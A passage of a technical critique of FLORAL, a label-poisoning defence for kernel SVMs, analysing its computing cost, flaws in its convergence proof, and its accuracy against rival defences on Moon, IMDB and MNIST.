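The projection must move $\lambda$ by at least $|\tilde y^\top\lambda|/\sqrt n$, its distance to the hyperplane $\tilde y^\top\lambda = 0$. After the first few rounds, the old $\lambda$ satisfies the equality constraint for the previous round's flips, so this minimum distance depends on how the two rounds' flips differ, and flips in opposite classes can cancel in the sum $\tilde y^\top\lambda$.

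With 500 points, one flip has a small effect on each dual variable, but the gradient step is also small. If the labels that change between rounds leave an imbalance equal to one flipped point with a dual variable of 0.1, the projection shifts each unclipped dual variable by $0.2/500 = 0.0004$. A gradient component of 1 causes a shift of the same size when the step size is 0.0004, which is in the middle of the range that Bal and colleagues try.

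The forced moves don't shrink with the step size. After two of the tenfold reductions used on Moon, the forced move in this example is a hundred times larger than the gradient's contribution. So reducing the step size isn't enough to make $\lambda$ settle while the adversary keeps drawing new flips. The convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming a fixed response near the equilibrium.

A projection can never move $\lambda$ further from zero, because setting every dual variable to zero satisfies the constraints for any labels. In the example with $\eta = 0$, the sum of the squared dual variables falls from 0.74 to 0.38. Late in training, when the gradient steps are tiny, new flips therefore tend to shrink the dual variables rather than fit the SVM more precisely.

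### Computing cost

Most of the computation in a round goes into the gradient. To avoid building $\tilde Q$, the learner can multiply each $\lambda_j$ by $\tilde y_j$, multiply the resulting vector by $K$, and then multiply each entry $i$ of the result by $\tilde y_i$. This takes about $n^2$ multiplications, and the only large object in memory is $K$.

| | Moon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | 500 | 20,000 |
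| Entries in $K$ | 250,000 | 400 million |
| Memory for $K$ at 8 bytes per entry | 2 MB | 3.2 GB |
| Multiplications per gradient | 250,000 | 400 million |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 |

The IMDB run needs about $4\times10^{11}$ multiplications for all its gradients, which an ordinary computer can handle. Computing $K$ takes nearly as many, because each review is a vector of 768 numbers. Memory becomes the bottleneck on larger datasets, and for a million points $K$ would take up 8 terabytes.

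By comparison, ranking the points and projecting take little computation. Each pass of the fixed-point iteration takes time proportional to $n$, and Bal and colleagues allow at most 1,000 passes. Even if the learner used all of them on IMDB, it would handle only about 20 million values per round. A general-purpose quadratic programming solver could be much slower, so they switch to the fixed-point iteration for large datasets.

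The tolerance for the iteration is $10^{-21}$, far smaller than double-precision arithmetic can resolve for typical values of $\mu$. So in practice, the loop stops when $\mu$ repeats exactly, when the constraint holds exactly, or when it reaches its limit on passes.

### Which classifier comes out?

The loop ends with a vector $\lambda$, but a prediction also needs labels and a constant $b$. Bal and colleagues write the classifier with the labels $y_j$, which, read literally, are the received labels. But the final $\lambda$ comes from a step on the altered labels $\tilde y$ and satisfies the constraint for those labels. The paper doesn't discuss this mismatch or explain how to set $b$, so anyone reproducing the results would need to check both choices in the code that Bal and colleagues released.

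The choice can change predictions. Suppose the worked round is the last, and $b$ is set, as is common, by averaging $y_i - \sum_j\lambda_j y_j K_{ij}$ over the points whose dual variables are strictly between 0 and $C$. With the received labels, the classifier is about $f(x) = 1.54x + 0.69$ and gets all four points right. With the altered labels throughout, it is about $f(x) = 0.75x + 0.83$ and puts the point at $-1$ in the positive class.

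Using the received labels seems more sensible, since the classifier would otherwise depend directly on the last random draw of flips. But this also restores any wrong label that the last round's flips had corrected, so lasting protection has to come from the weights in $\lambda$.

The constant $b$ is also harder to choose than in ordinary SVM training. The averaging formula assumes that points with multipliers strictly between the limits are on the margin, which is true at an optimum but not during training. In the worked round, the three points give 0.49, 1.75 and 0.25 for $b$ with the altered labels. The shortcut $b = \mu/\eta$ gives 3.93, because most of $\mu$ comes from restoring the constraint.

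### Adversaries that a formula can replace

When an adversary changes the inputs instead of the labels, the learner can sometimes replace it with a formula. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, study linear classifiers whose adversary can shift each input by a vector of length at most $\delta$. For a weight vector $\beta$ and a loss $h$ that falls as the margin grows, the worst shift turns the loss on point $i$ into

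$$h\bigl(y_i x_i^\top\beta - \delta\|\beta\|_*\bigr).$$

The norm $\|\beta\|_*$ is the most that a shift of length 1 can change the score. The remaining problem no longer includes the adversary and is convex.

For classification, they solve this problem by projected gradient descent too. They replace the norm with an extra variable, which they constrain to be at least as large as the norm. If the adversary may change every feature by up to $\delta$, the projection again requires solving a piecewise-linear equation, which they do by sorting. But their constraint set is the same in every round, so with a suitable step size, standard theory guarantees that the gap to the best objective value shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$ in the number of steps $t$, or $1/t^2$ with momentum.

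Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extend the idea to kernels by letting the adversary shift the feature vector $\phi(x_i)$ rather than the input itself. With the squared loss, the worst case is

$$\bigl(|y_i - f(x_i)| + \delta\|f\|\bigr)^2,$$

where $\|f\|$ is the length of the weight vector in feature space. Shifting the input would be harder to analyse, because the adversary's problem is then generally intractable for a nonlinear kernel. A large enough $\delta$ in feature space also covers a given range of input shifts, so the formula bounds the damage from those as well.

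They solve the resulting convex problem by repeated kernel ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on $\|f\|^2$, reweighting the data points each time. A few repetitions are usually enough, but each takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. For 20,000 points that is about $8\times10^{12}$ operations, 20 times as many as all the gradients in FLORAL's IMDB run took. An approximate solver could reduce this to order $n^2$.

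Neither method trains against flipped labels, and no such formula absorbs FLORAL's flips into a single convex problem.

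## What the convergence theorem proves

FLORAL's label flips depend on the dual variables, so standard convergence theory for a fixed convex problem doesn't cover the whole training loop. Bal and colleagues instead state a local result about an equilibrium $(\hat\lambda, \hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the adversary's response to $\hat\lambda$ and the learner's step on those labels leaves $\hat\lambda$ unchanged. If training starts close enough to $\hat\lambda$, it stays close and converges to it. This result is true under suitable assumptions, but the published proof doesn't establish it. The result also applies to a simpler algorithm than the one used in the experiments.

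### The lemmas, the theorem and the proposition

Let $\tilde y_t$ be the altered labels in round $t$. Let $z_t$ be the dual variables after the gradient step but before the projection, and let $\hat z$ be the corresponding vector at the equilibrium. Bal and colleagues measure distance in the maximum norm $\|v\|_\infty$, which is the largest absolute value among the entries of $v$.

Lemma 1 concerns the projection. It limits how far apart two vectors can be afterwards, given how far apart they were before and whether their labels differ:

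$$\|\lambda_t - \hat\lambda\|_\infty \le \|z_t - \hat z\|_\infty + \kappa_y\|\tilde y_t - \hat y\|_\infty.$$

Lemma 2 does the same for the gradient step. It bounds the distance $\|z_t - \hat z\|_\infty$ by $\kappa_\lambda$ times the distance from $\hat\lambda$ before the round, plus $\kappa_y'$ times the label difference $\|\tilde y_t - \hat y\|_\infty$.

The constant $\kappa_\lambda$ is the maximum norm of the matrix $I - \eta\tilde Q$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's largest entry. Bal and colleagues state that $\kappa_\lambda$ is below 1 for a small enough step size $\eta$. The constants $\kappa_y$ and $\kappa_y'$ measure sensitivity to label changes, and $\kappa_y'$ is proportional to $\eta$.

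By Theorem 3.1, the equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable if $\eta$ is small enough. This means that for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that if every entry of $\lambda_0$ is within $\delta$ of its equilibrium value, then every entry stays within $\varepsilon$ of that value in all later rounds, and $\lambda_t$ converges to $\hat\lambda$.

The idea of the proof is simple. Suppose that the $k$-th largest entry of $\hat\lambda$ is strictly larger than the next one, and let $\delta'$ be half the gap. If every entry of $\lambda$ is within $\delta'$ of its equilibrium value, the same $k$ points are still on top, so the adversary chooses the same flips. Both label terms then vanish, and the lemmas combine to give

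$$\|\lambda_t - \hat\lambda\|_\infty \le \kappa_\lambda\|\lambda_{t-1} - \hat\lambda\|_\infty.$$

With $\kappa_\lambda < 1$, the distance shrinks every round, so the flips never change again. Training is then projected gradient descent on one fixed SVM problem.

Proposition 1 extends this to any starting point, provided that

$$\frac{2(\kappa_y + \kappa_y')k}{1 - \kappa_\lambda} < \delta'$$

and the step size is small enough. The left side bounds how far changing labels can keep pushing $\lambda$ away from $\hat\lambda$. If that is less than $\delta'$, training eventually enters the region where the flips are fixed, and the local argument takes over.

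### The gradient step can increase the largest error

The maximum norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. Flipping labels changes only signs in $\tilde Q$, so for $\eta$ no larger than 1 divided by the largest diagonal entry of $K$,

$$\kappa_\lambda = \max_i\Bigl(|1 - \eta K_{ii}| + \eta\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}|\Bigr) = 1 - \eta\,\min_i\Bigl(K_{ii} - \sum_{j\neq i}|K_{ij}|\Bigr).$$

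$\kappa_\lambda$ is below 1 only if $K$ is strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that every diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the other absolute entries in its row. If some row violates this condition, $\kappa_\lambda$ is at least 1 for every positive step size $\eta$, so making $\eta$ smaller doesn't help. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications*, prove a general version of the result for the case where the condition holds. In their version, the shrinkage per step depends on the smallest amount by which a diagonal entry exceeds the sum for its row.

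With the RBF kernel the diagonal entries are 1, so each point's similarities to all the others must add up to less than 1. Dense data violate this badly. Moon's 500 training points lie in a square with sides of length 5. If they were spread evenly, there would be 20 per unit of area, and the similarities of a point near the middle would add up to about $20\pi/\gamma - 1$, which is roughly 120, 60 and 5 for the three values of $\gamma$ that Bal and colleagues use (0.5, 1 and 10). The real points are concentrated on two crescents, so the sums should typically be higher.

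On IMDB, each review's average similarity to the other 19,999 would have to be below 0.00005. With $\gamma = 0.005$, two reviews have a similarity that low only if their embeddings are more than about 44.5 apart. A typical pair seems unlikely to be that far apart, since a model fine-tuned on sentiment tends to place reviews of the same sentiment close together.

Davydov and colleagues also allow norms that weight each coordinate separately, but for the RBF kernel, suitable weights exist only if the largest eigenvalue of $K$ is below 2. That eigenvalue is at least the average row sum of $K$, including the diagonal, so on Moon it should be well above 2 for all three kernels.

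### So can the projection

Lemma 1 has a similar problem. Suppose the labels are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and all four dual variables stay strictly between 0 and $C$. The projection then only has to restore $\tilde y^\top\lambda = 0$, which it does by subtracting $\tilde y\,(\tilde y^\top z)/4$ from $z$. The difference between two vectors changes in the same way. If that difference is $v = (1, -1, 1, 1)$ before the projection, then $\tilde y^\top v = -2$, and afterwards it is

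$$(1, -1, 1, 1) + \tfrac12(1, 1, -1, -1) = (1.5,\, -0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0.5).$$

The largest entry has grown from 1 to 1.5, whereas Lemma 1 says that it can't grow if the labels are the same.

The mistake is in how the proof bounds the derivative of the projection. If $m$ dual variables are strictly between their limits, the derivative of each such $\lambda_i$ with respect to $z$ has one entry of $1 - 1/m$ and $m - 1$ entries of size $1/m$. Bal and colleagues bound the largest entry, which is at most 1. But the change in $\lambda_i$ depends on all the entries, and their absolute values add up to $2 - 2/m$. For $m = 4$ the sum is 1.5, as in the example. The bound used for $\kappa_y$ contains the same mistake.

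The proof fails because the equality constraint ties the dual variables together. Clipping alone would not break the proof, since it treats each dual variable separately, and Davydov and colleagues prove that such steps never increase the maximum norm. A smaller step size cannot fix the proof, because $\kappa_\lambda$ approaches 1 as $\eta$ approaches 0, while the factor $2 - 2/m$ stays close to 2 when $m$ is large.

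### A full round that moves away from equilibrium

These could be flaws in two separate bounds that cancel when the steps are combined, but they don't. Take three points close together, each with similarity 0.9 to the other two, and a fourth point so far away that its similarity to them is practically zero. All four received labels are positive, $C = 10$ and $k = 1$. This is an artificial dataset, but it has an equilibrium without ties: the adversary flips the fourth label, and the learner's optimal dual variables are

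$$\hat\lambda \approx (0.345,\, 0.345,\, 0.345,\, 1.034).$$

Training now starts at $\hat\lambda + (0.1, -0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ with a step size of 0.1. The fourth dual variable is still the largest, so the adversary makes the same flip. The table shows how the difference $\lambda - \hat\lambda$ changes over one round.

| | Difference from equilibrium | Largest absolute entry | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
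| Start | $(0.1,\,-0.1,\,-0.1,\,-0.1)$ | 0.1 | 0.200 |
| After the gradient step | $(0.108,\,-0.09,\,-0.09,\,-0.09)$ | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| After the projection | $(0.1035,\,-0.0945,\,-0.0945,\,-0.0855)$ | 0.1035 | 0.189 |

The first entry grows because the gradient at the first point also depends on its neighbours. The first point's dual variable is too large, which on its own would give it a positive gradient error of 0.1. But its two neighbours' dual variables are too small and together contribute $-0.18$, so the step raises the first point's dual variable further. A smaller step size makes the increase smaller, but the largest entry still grows.

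The proof's central inequality is false, even very close to an equilibrium with no ties. The theorem might still be true, because the Euclidean length of the difference shrinks in the same round.

### Repairing the proof with Euclidean distance

Assume that $K$ is positive definite, so that its smallest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\min}$ is above zero, and call its largest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\max}$. The RBF kernel satisfies this whenever no two training inputs are identical. Keep the labels fixed at $\hat y$. The repair needs two standard facts:

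- The matrix $\tilde Q$ has the same eigenvalues as $K$, so the gradient step multiplies the Euclidean distance between two vectors by at most $\rho = \max(|1 - \eta\sigma_{\min}|,\, |1 - \eta\sigma_{\max}|)$.
- Projecting two vectors onto the same convex set never increases the Euclidean distance between them.

Since $\hat\lambda$ doesn't move in a round, it follows that

$$\|\lambda_t - \hat\lambda\|_2 \le \rho\,\|\lambda_{t-1} - \hat\lambda\|_2,$$

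and $\rho$ is below 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and $2/\sigma_{\max}$.

The rest of the original argument now works. No entry of a vector is larger than its Euclidean length, so the flips stay the same as long as $\|\lambda - \hat\lambda\|_2 < \delta'$. This distance only shrinks during training, so training never leaves the region. A vector's Euclidean length is at most $\sqrt n$ times its maximum norm, so Theorem 3.1 holds with $\delta = \min(\varepsilon, \delta')/\sqrt n$ for an adversary that always flips the top $k$. On Moon, this starting region is about 22 times narrower than in the published proof.

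Without positive definiteness, training may never reach $\hat\lambda$. For example, if two training points have identical inputs and labels, moving a little weight from one to the other leaves the classifier unchanged. Training that starts at another optimal $\lambda$ near $\hat\lambda$ then stays there. With fixed labels, the distance to $\hat\lambda$ still can't grow, and the training objective still falls. *Broximal Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a standard bound for any smooth convex objective. If $\eta \le 1/\sigma_{\max}$, each round lowers the objective by at least $\|\lambda_{t-1} - \lambda_t\|_2^2/(2\eta)$, so it falls whenever the dual variables move.

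### How slow the convergence can be

For small step sizes, $\rho = 1 - \eta\sigma_{\min}$. *Exact Worst-Case Convergence Rates of the Proximal Gradient Method* (Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur, 2017) shows that no better rate holds for all problems with the same smallest and largest eigenvalues. The textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) expresses the standard result in terms of the condition number, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. A large condition number means slow convergence.

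RBF Gram matrices on dense data usually have tiny eigenvalues. For any pair of training points, $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 1 minus their similarity. With $\gamma = 1$, two points 0.1 apart bring $\sigma_{\min}$ below 0.01, and three points on a line, each 0.1 from the next, bring it below 0.0002. With a constant step size of 0.0007, the largest that Bal and colleagues try on Moon, halving the guaranteed distance would take about 100,000 rounds if $\sigma_{\min}$ were 0.01 and 5 million if it were 0.0002.

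The runs on Moon last 500 rounds, and their step sizes add up to at most about 0.155. If we ignore the projection, a run multiplies an error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$ by about $e^{-0.155\sigma}$. For $\sigma = 1$, about 86% of the error remains at the end.

The classifier can converge quickly even when $\lambda$ converges slowly. An error $v$ in the dual variables moves the weight vector $w$ a distance of $\sqrt{v^\top\tilde Q v}$, which is small in exactly the directions where $\lambda$ converges slowly. Tiny eigenvalues are therefore fairly harmless in ordinary SVM training. But FLORAL's adversary ranks points by their dual variables, so errors that barely affect the classifier can still change which labels the adversary flips.

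### An equilibrium may not exist

The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists, which isn't always true. For example, there is none for five points so far apart that $K$ is practically the identity matrix, with three positive labels, two negative ones, $k = 1$ and $C = 10$. If the altered labels contain $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the optimal dual variable is $2n_-/5$ for every positive point and $2n_+/5$ for every negative point, so the smaller class has the larger dual variables.

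- If the adversary flips a positive label, there are two positives and three negatives. The positives have dual variables of 1.2 and the negatives 0.8. The flipped point is now negative, so the adversary would rather flip one of the remaining positives.
- If the adversary flips a negative label, there are four positives with 0.4 and one negative with 1.6. The flipped point is now positive, so the adversary would rather flip the remaining negative.

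Whichever label the adversary flips, the learner's best response makes a different flip better for the adversary. If the flips ever stopped changing, the dual variables would converge to the learner's best response, and the adversary would switch again. So even with a deterministic top-$k$ rule, training never settles on one set of flips. The kernel doesn't cause this, since $K$ is as diagonally dominant as it can be.

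### Ties are common

Bal and colleagues assume that the adversary's response to $\hat\lambda$ is unique, which requires the $k$-th largest dual variable to be strictly larger than the next. Margin violators all have dual variables equal to $C$, so the assumption fails whenever the equilibrium classifier has more than $k$ violators.

Ties are likely when the data are poisoned. Suppose the real attacker has flipped 125 of Moon's 500 labels and $k = 5$. A classifier that resists the attack should contradict many of those 125 labels, and each label it contradicts is a violator unless the simulated adversary has flipped it back. Six violators are enough for a tie, so ignoring wrong labels, as a defence should, takes the equilibrium outside the theorem's scope here.

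A large enough $C$ would remove these ties, because an RBF kernel can separate any labelling of distinct points and no violators would remain. But the classifier would then fit all the altered labels, including every poisoned label the adversary had not changed.

Ties also occur without violators. If an SVM has only two support vectors, one in each class, the constraint $\tilde y^\top\lambda = 0$ forces their dual variables to be equal, which creates a tie when $k = 1$.

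### The theorem covers a different adversary

The proof uses a deterministic top-$k$ rule, but the algorithm redraws its flips every round, so being close to $\hat\lambda$ doesn't keep the flips fixed. With $k = 5$ and $B = 10$, two consecutive draws from the same candidates have a 1 in 252 chance of being identical.

In fact, redrawing rules out convergence to any equilibrium that meets the theorem's assumptions. Suppose that $\lambda_t$ converged to some $\lambda^*$ while the adversary kept redrawing. After each round, the dual variables satisfy the constraint for that round's labels. Some set of $B$ candidates must recur forever, and every choice $S$ of $k$ points from it will then recur too, with probability 1. In the limit, $\lambda^*$ must satisfy the constraint for all of these choices at once:

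$$y^\top\lambda^* = 2\sum_{i\in S} y_i\lambda^*_i \quad\text{for every } S.$$

Replacing one point in $S$ with another candidate must not change the sum, so $y_i\lambda_i^*$ has to be the same for all $B$ candidates. The candidates must therefore have the same dual variable and, unless that value is zero, the same received label. But if all $B$ candidates tie and $B$ is larger than $k$, the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th dual variables are equal, which the theorem excludes.

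This argument doesn't depend on the step size or the kernel. In the algorithm as published, $\lambda_t$ could at most be expected to keep fluctuating within some limited region. Proving that would require a different kind of theorem, about the long-run distribution of $\lambda_t$ or its average. The published result applies to the algorithm only if $B = k$, which removes the randomness, but the experiments use $B = 2k$.

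Because the theorem is local, it also doesn't cover the early rounds. Training starts with every dual variable at zero, so the initial distance from $\hat\lambda$ is the largest entry of $\hat\lambda$. The proof guarantees fixed flips only in a region whose radius is at most half that entry, so the starting point is always outside it.

### Proposition 1 asks for large steps

Proposition 1 would cover a start at zero, but its condition is practically impossible to meet. The condition requires $\kappa_\lambda < 1$, and hence diagonal dominance. If this holds and the lemmas are correct as stated, the denominator $1 - \kappa_\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to the step size $\eta$. The numerator doesn't, because $\kappa_y$ contains the term $C/m$, where $m$ is again the number of dual variables strictly between their limits. A smaller step size therefore makes the condition harder to satisfy, but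 the proposition also requires a small step size.

To see how large the step would have to be, use the following bounds for the RBF kernel. The denominator is at most $\eta$, $\kappa_y$ is at least $C/n$, and $\delta'$ is at most $C/2$, since all dual variables are between 0 and $C$. The condition then implies

$$\frac{2kC}{n\eta} < \frac{C}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta > \frac{4k}{n}.$$

In the experiments, $k$ is at least 1% of $n$, so the step size would have to exceed 0.04. The largest step size Bal and colleagues try is 0.0007, which is 57 times too small.

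Part of this gap comes from a loose estimate. The proof bounds the label difference $\|\tilde y_t - \hat y\|_\infty$ by $2k$, but flipping a label changes one entry by 2 and the maximum norm takes only the largest entry, so the bound should be 2 however many labels change. The requirement then drops to $\eta > 4/n$, or 0.008 on Moon, which is still about eleven times the largest step size.

Any such condition also has to be restrictive, because convergence to $\hat\lambda$ from every starting point is possible only if the game has no other equilibrium. Moving the point at $-2$ in the four-point example to $-1.5$ gives a game with two equilibria. Both involve ties, so $\delta' = 0$ and the condition fails, as it should.

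### Convergence does not bound test error

Even if someone proved that the published algorithm always converges quickly from any starting point, we would not know whether the resulting classifier is accurate.

The convergence theorem doesn't bound test error, because that would need an assumption about how the received labels relate to the true ones, and the theorem makes none. Suppose every received label is reversed. The matrix $\tilde Q$ doesn't change, because it contains only products of two labels. The constraint $\tilde y^\top\lambda = 0$ has the same solutions, and the adversary's choices depend only on $\lambda$. With the same random draws, the dual variables therefore follow the same path and converge as before, but the final classifier gives the opposite prediction for every input. If its test error was 3% with the original labels, it is now 97%. Certificates such as those of Mohgaonkar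 and colleagues address whether an attacker who can flip up to a stated number of labels could change a given prediction.

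## Accuracy under poisoned labels in experiments

Bal and colleagues trained FLORAL and several rival defences on three datasets with 5% to 40% of the labels wrong, then tested them on correctly labelled data. FLORAL was more accurate than a plain SVM in most settings, by up to ten percentage points. Its lead over the best rival defence was smaller and often disappeared, and some choices in the experimental design favoured it.

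### Datasets and attacks

The Moon dataset has 2,000 points, 500 of them for training. The attack flips the labels of the points farthest from a linear boundary fitted to the clean labels, and the share of labels flipped rises in steps of 5 percentage points up to 25%.

IMDB has 50,000 reviews labeled positive or negative, of which 20,000 are used for training. Each review is represented by 768 numbers, an embedding from the language model RoBERTa after fine-tuning on IMDB. To choose which labels to flip, Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the clean labels and ranked the training reviews by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They then flipped the labels of the top 10%, 25%, 30%, 35% or 40%.

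The MNIST experiments use 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with 5%, 10% or 25% of the labels flipped. The real attacker uses randomised top-k, the same rule as FLORAL's simulated adversary. MNIST is therefore the most favourable of the three tests for FLORAL, because it trains against the same kind of attack that poisoned the labels.

Each accuracy is an average over five runs with different splits into training and test data. Bal and colleagues give two figures for each method. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any point during training, and "Last" is the accuracy at the end. The figures below are "Last" unless stated otherwise, because finding the best round requires correctly labelled data, which the defender is not supposed to have. "Best" probably overstates FLORAL's performance in particular, because its random flips keep the classifier fluctuating and the highest of 500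 readings includes some luck.

### The rival defences

- LN-SVM is the kernel correction of Biggio and colleagues, which assumes that labels flip independently at a known rate.
- Curie clusters the training points and drops those whose labels make them outliers within their cluster.
- LS-SVM is the label sanitisation of Paudice and colleagues. It relabels a point when a large enough share of its nearest neighbours has the other label. The number of neighbours is 20 on Moon and 1,000 on IMDB.
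- K-LID gives training points different weights in the SVM. The weights depend on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point.
- NN is a small neural network with two hidden layers and no defence.
- NN-PGD is the same network with adversarial training against altered inputs. It defends against a different attack, and on Moon it does so only slightly: it shifts each coordinate by at most 0.03, while the coordinates span 5 units.

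On IMDB, RoBERTa itself takes the place of the two small networks.

All the SVM-based baselines use FLORAL's training loop without the simulated label flips, so a difference between FLORAL and the plain SVM comes from the simulated flips, not the solver. But the loop probably stops far from the optimum on the Moon dataset, so the plain SVM there isn't the one a standard solver would return.

### Final accuracy on the main datasets

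The table uses $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$ for Moon, $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.005$ for IMDB, and $C = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.005$ for MNIST. The last column reports NN-PGD for Moon and MNIST, and RoBERTa for IMDB.

| Wrong labels | FLORAL | Plain SVM | LN-SVM | Curie | LS-SVM | K-LID | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, none | 0.966 | 0.968 | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.881 | 0.966 | 0.964 |
| Moon, 5% | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.903 | 0.881 | 0.964 | 0.937 |
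| Moon, 10% | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.853 |
| Moon, 15% | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.858 | 0.823 | 0.826 | 0.871 |
| Moon, 20% | 0.865 | 0.771 | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.853 |
| Moon, 25% | 0.768 | 0.717 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.690 | 0.655 |
| IMDB, 25% | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.888 | 0.861 |
| IMDB, 40% | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.706 | 0.859 | 0.772 |
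| MNIST, none | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0.940 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| MNIST, 25% | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.712 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.712 | 0.750 |

On Moon, FLORAL's advantage appears mainly when at least 15% of the labels are poisoned. It leads the plain SVM by 9.4 points at both 15% and 20%, and by 5.1 points at 25%. At 10% the lead is less than a point, and Curie and K-LID do as well as FLORAL.

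The tables give averages without standard deviations, so it's hard to tell which small differences are real. FLORAL does a point better with 15% wrong labels than with 10%, even though the attack flips the farthest points, so the 15% set should contain all the flips in the 10% set and some more. The figures probably vary by a point or so for reasons unrelated to the defence, though extra flips can occasionally help the learner, as the four-point example showed. The leads of five to nine points are less likely to come from this variation.

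With 25% of labels poisoned, accuracy peaks at 0.753 for the plain SVM and 0.801 for FLORAL. Both lose more than three percentage points with further training, and FLORAL's lead is about as large at the end as at the peak. Stopping the plain SVM early would therefore not close the gap.

The choice of kernel matters more. Bal and colleagues also ran Moon with $\gamma = 0.5$, and again with $C = 100$ and $\gamma = 10$, and describe both settings as non-optimal. FLORAL has the highest final accuracy in only two of the six combinations of these settings with poison levels of 5%, 10% and 25%. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10% wrong labels, it ends slightly below the plain SVM (0.874 against 0.878), while Curie reaches 0.889. With $\gamma = 10$ and 25% wrong labels, Curie leads with 0.744 to FLORAL's 0.720. Someone whose labels may be poisoned can't easily tell which kernel is best, because ordinary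 cross-validation would score each kernel on the poisoned labels.

On MNIST, FLORAL clearly beats the plain SVM, by 5.8 points with 10% of labels poisoned and 8.9 points with 25%. Other defences come close. LS-SVM is 0.1 points behind FLORAL at 10%, and Curie is 0.8 points behind at 25%. Curie's peak accuracy at 25% is 0.887, well above FLORAL's 0.853. MNIST is also the dataset on which the attack follows FLORAL's own rule.

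### RoBERTa and the source of the embeddings

The main comparison on IMDB is between FLORAL and RoBERTa. With 40% wrong labels, RoBERTa's final accuracy is 0.772 and FLORAL's is 0.864, a gap of 9.2 points. A plain SVM on the same embeddings gets 0.858, so replacing RoBERTa's classifier with an SVM accounts for about 94% of the gap. FLORAL's simulated label flips add about half a point, or about 130 of the 25,000 test reviews. With 25% wrong labels, they add 0.1 points, and on clean data every method's accuracy is about 0.911.

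The gap between RoBERTa and the SVMs may come from the embeddings. If Bal and colleagues extracted them from a model fine-tuned on clean labels, the embeddings contained information from 20,000 correct labels that RoBERTa lacked when it trained on poisoned ones. A real defender couldn't obtain such embeddings because the attack takes away the correct labels.

Bal and colleagues don't state outright whether the model that produced their embeddings was fine-tuned on clean or poisoned labels. They describe extracting features from a fine-tuned model and mention no poisoned labels in its training. They also say that the model used to select the flips was fine-tuned on clean data. The results suggest clean labels too. At 40% poison, a head trained on RoBERTa's poisoned features would have to recover almost nine points of accuracy after the network had already fitted the wrong labels. That is possible,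 but clean embeddings are a simpler explanation. The embeddings therefore probably came from clean fine-tuning, though only the released code could settle the question.

This could make a large difference, as Dey and Islam (2026) show for a related problem in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They study an attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping 3% of the training labels. To find the flipped labels, they check how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label, much as LS-SVM does. They score the check by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

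For one attack, which makes the classifier mistake dogs for cats, they ran the same check on features from three sources:

| Features for the neighbour check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image encoder that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

Dey and Islam treat the clean-label network as an oracle control, not a defence, because anyone who has clean labels doesn't need to check them. Their experiment measures detection on images, so the numbers don't carry over to IMDB. But the SVMs on IMDB probably had the same advantage as the oracle control, which is features learned from clean labels. A fairer test would take the embeddings from RoBERTa before any fine-tuning on IMDB, or from a model fine-tuned on the poisoned labels.

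The attack on IMDB also targets RoBERTa more directly than the SVMs, since RoBERTa's own gradients select the flips. With 8,000 of 20,000 labels wrong, the plain SVM loses only 5.3 points of accuracy compared with clean data, while LS-SVM loses 20. LS-SVM presumably loses more because its relabelling rule changes correct labels wherever wrong ones dominate a neighbourhood.

Two further analyses on IMDB leave out the plain SVM, so they can't separate the effect of the flips from that of the SVM head either. In the first, FLORAL's final test loss is lower than RoBERTa's at 40% poison (0.439 against 0.551) but higher at 10% (0.259 against 0.231). The second compares the 25% of training reviews that most influence each model. The two sets overlap less as the share of wrong labels grows, which Bal and colleagues take as a sign that FLORAL finds more critical points. But they define influence by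 dual variables for FLORAL and by loss gradients for RoBERTa, so a plain SVM's ranking might diverge from RoBERTa's in the same way.

### alfa, alfa-tilt and LFA

The more demanding tests use the attacks of Xiao and colleagues and of Paudice and colleagues, which choose flips for the harm they do to a retrained classifier. These are the final accuracies on Moon:

| Attack | Wrong labels | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Best other rival |
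|---|---|---|---|---|
| alfa | 5% | 0.950 | 0.946 | LS-SVM, 0.964 |
| alfa | 10% | 0.902 | 0.893 | LS-SVM, 0.954 |
| alfa | 25% | 0.763 | 0.750 | Curie, 0.741 |
| alfa-tilt | 5% | 0.957 | 0.939 | LN-SVM, 0.956 |
| alfa-tilt | 10% | 0.928 | 0.886 | LN-SVM, 0.930 |
| alfa-tilt | 25% | 0.824 | 0.722 | LS-SVM, 0.791 |
| LFA | 5% | 0.954 | 0.967 | LN-SVM, 0.948 |
| LFA | 10% | 0.937 | 0.918 | LN-SVM, 0.938 |
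| LFA | 25% | 0.903 | 0.822 | LS-SVM, 0.906 |

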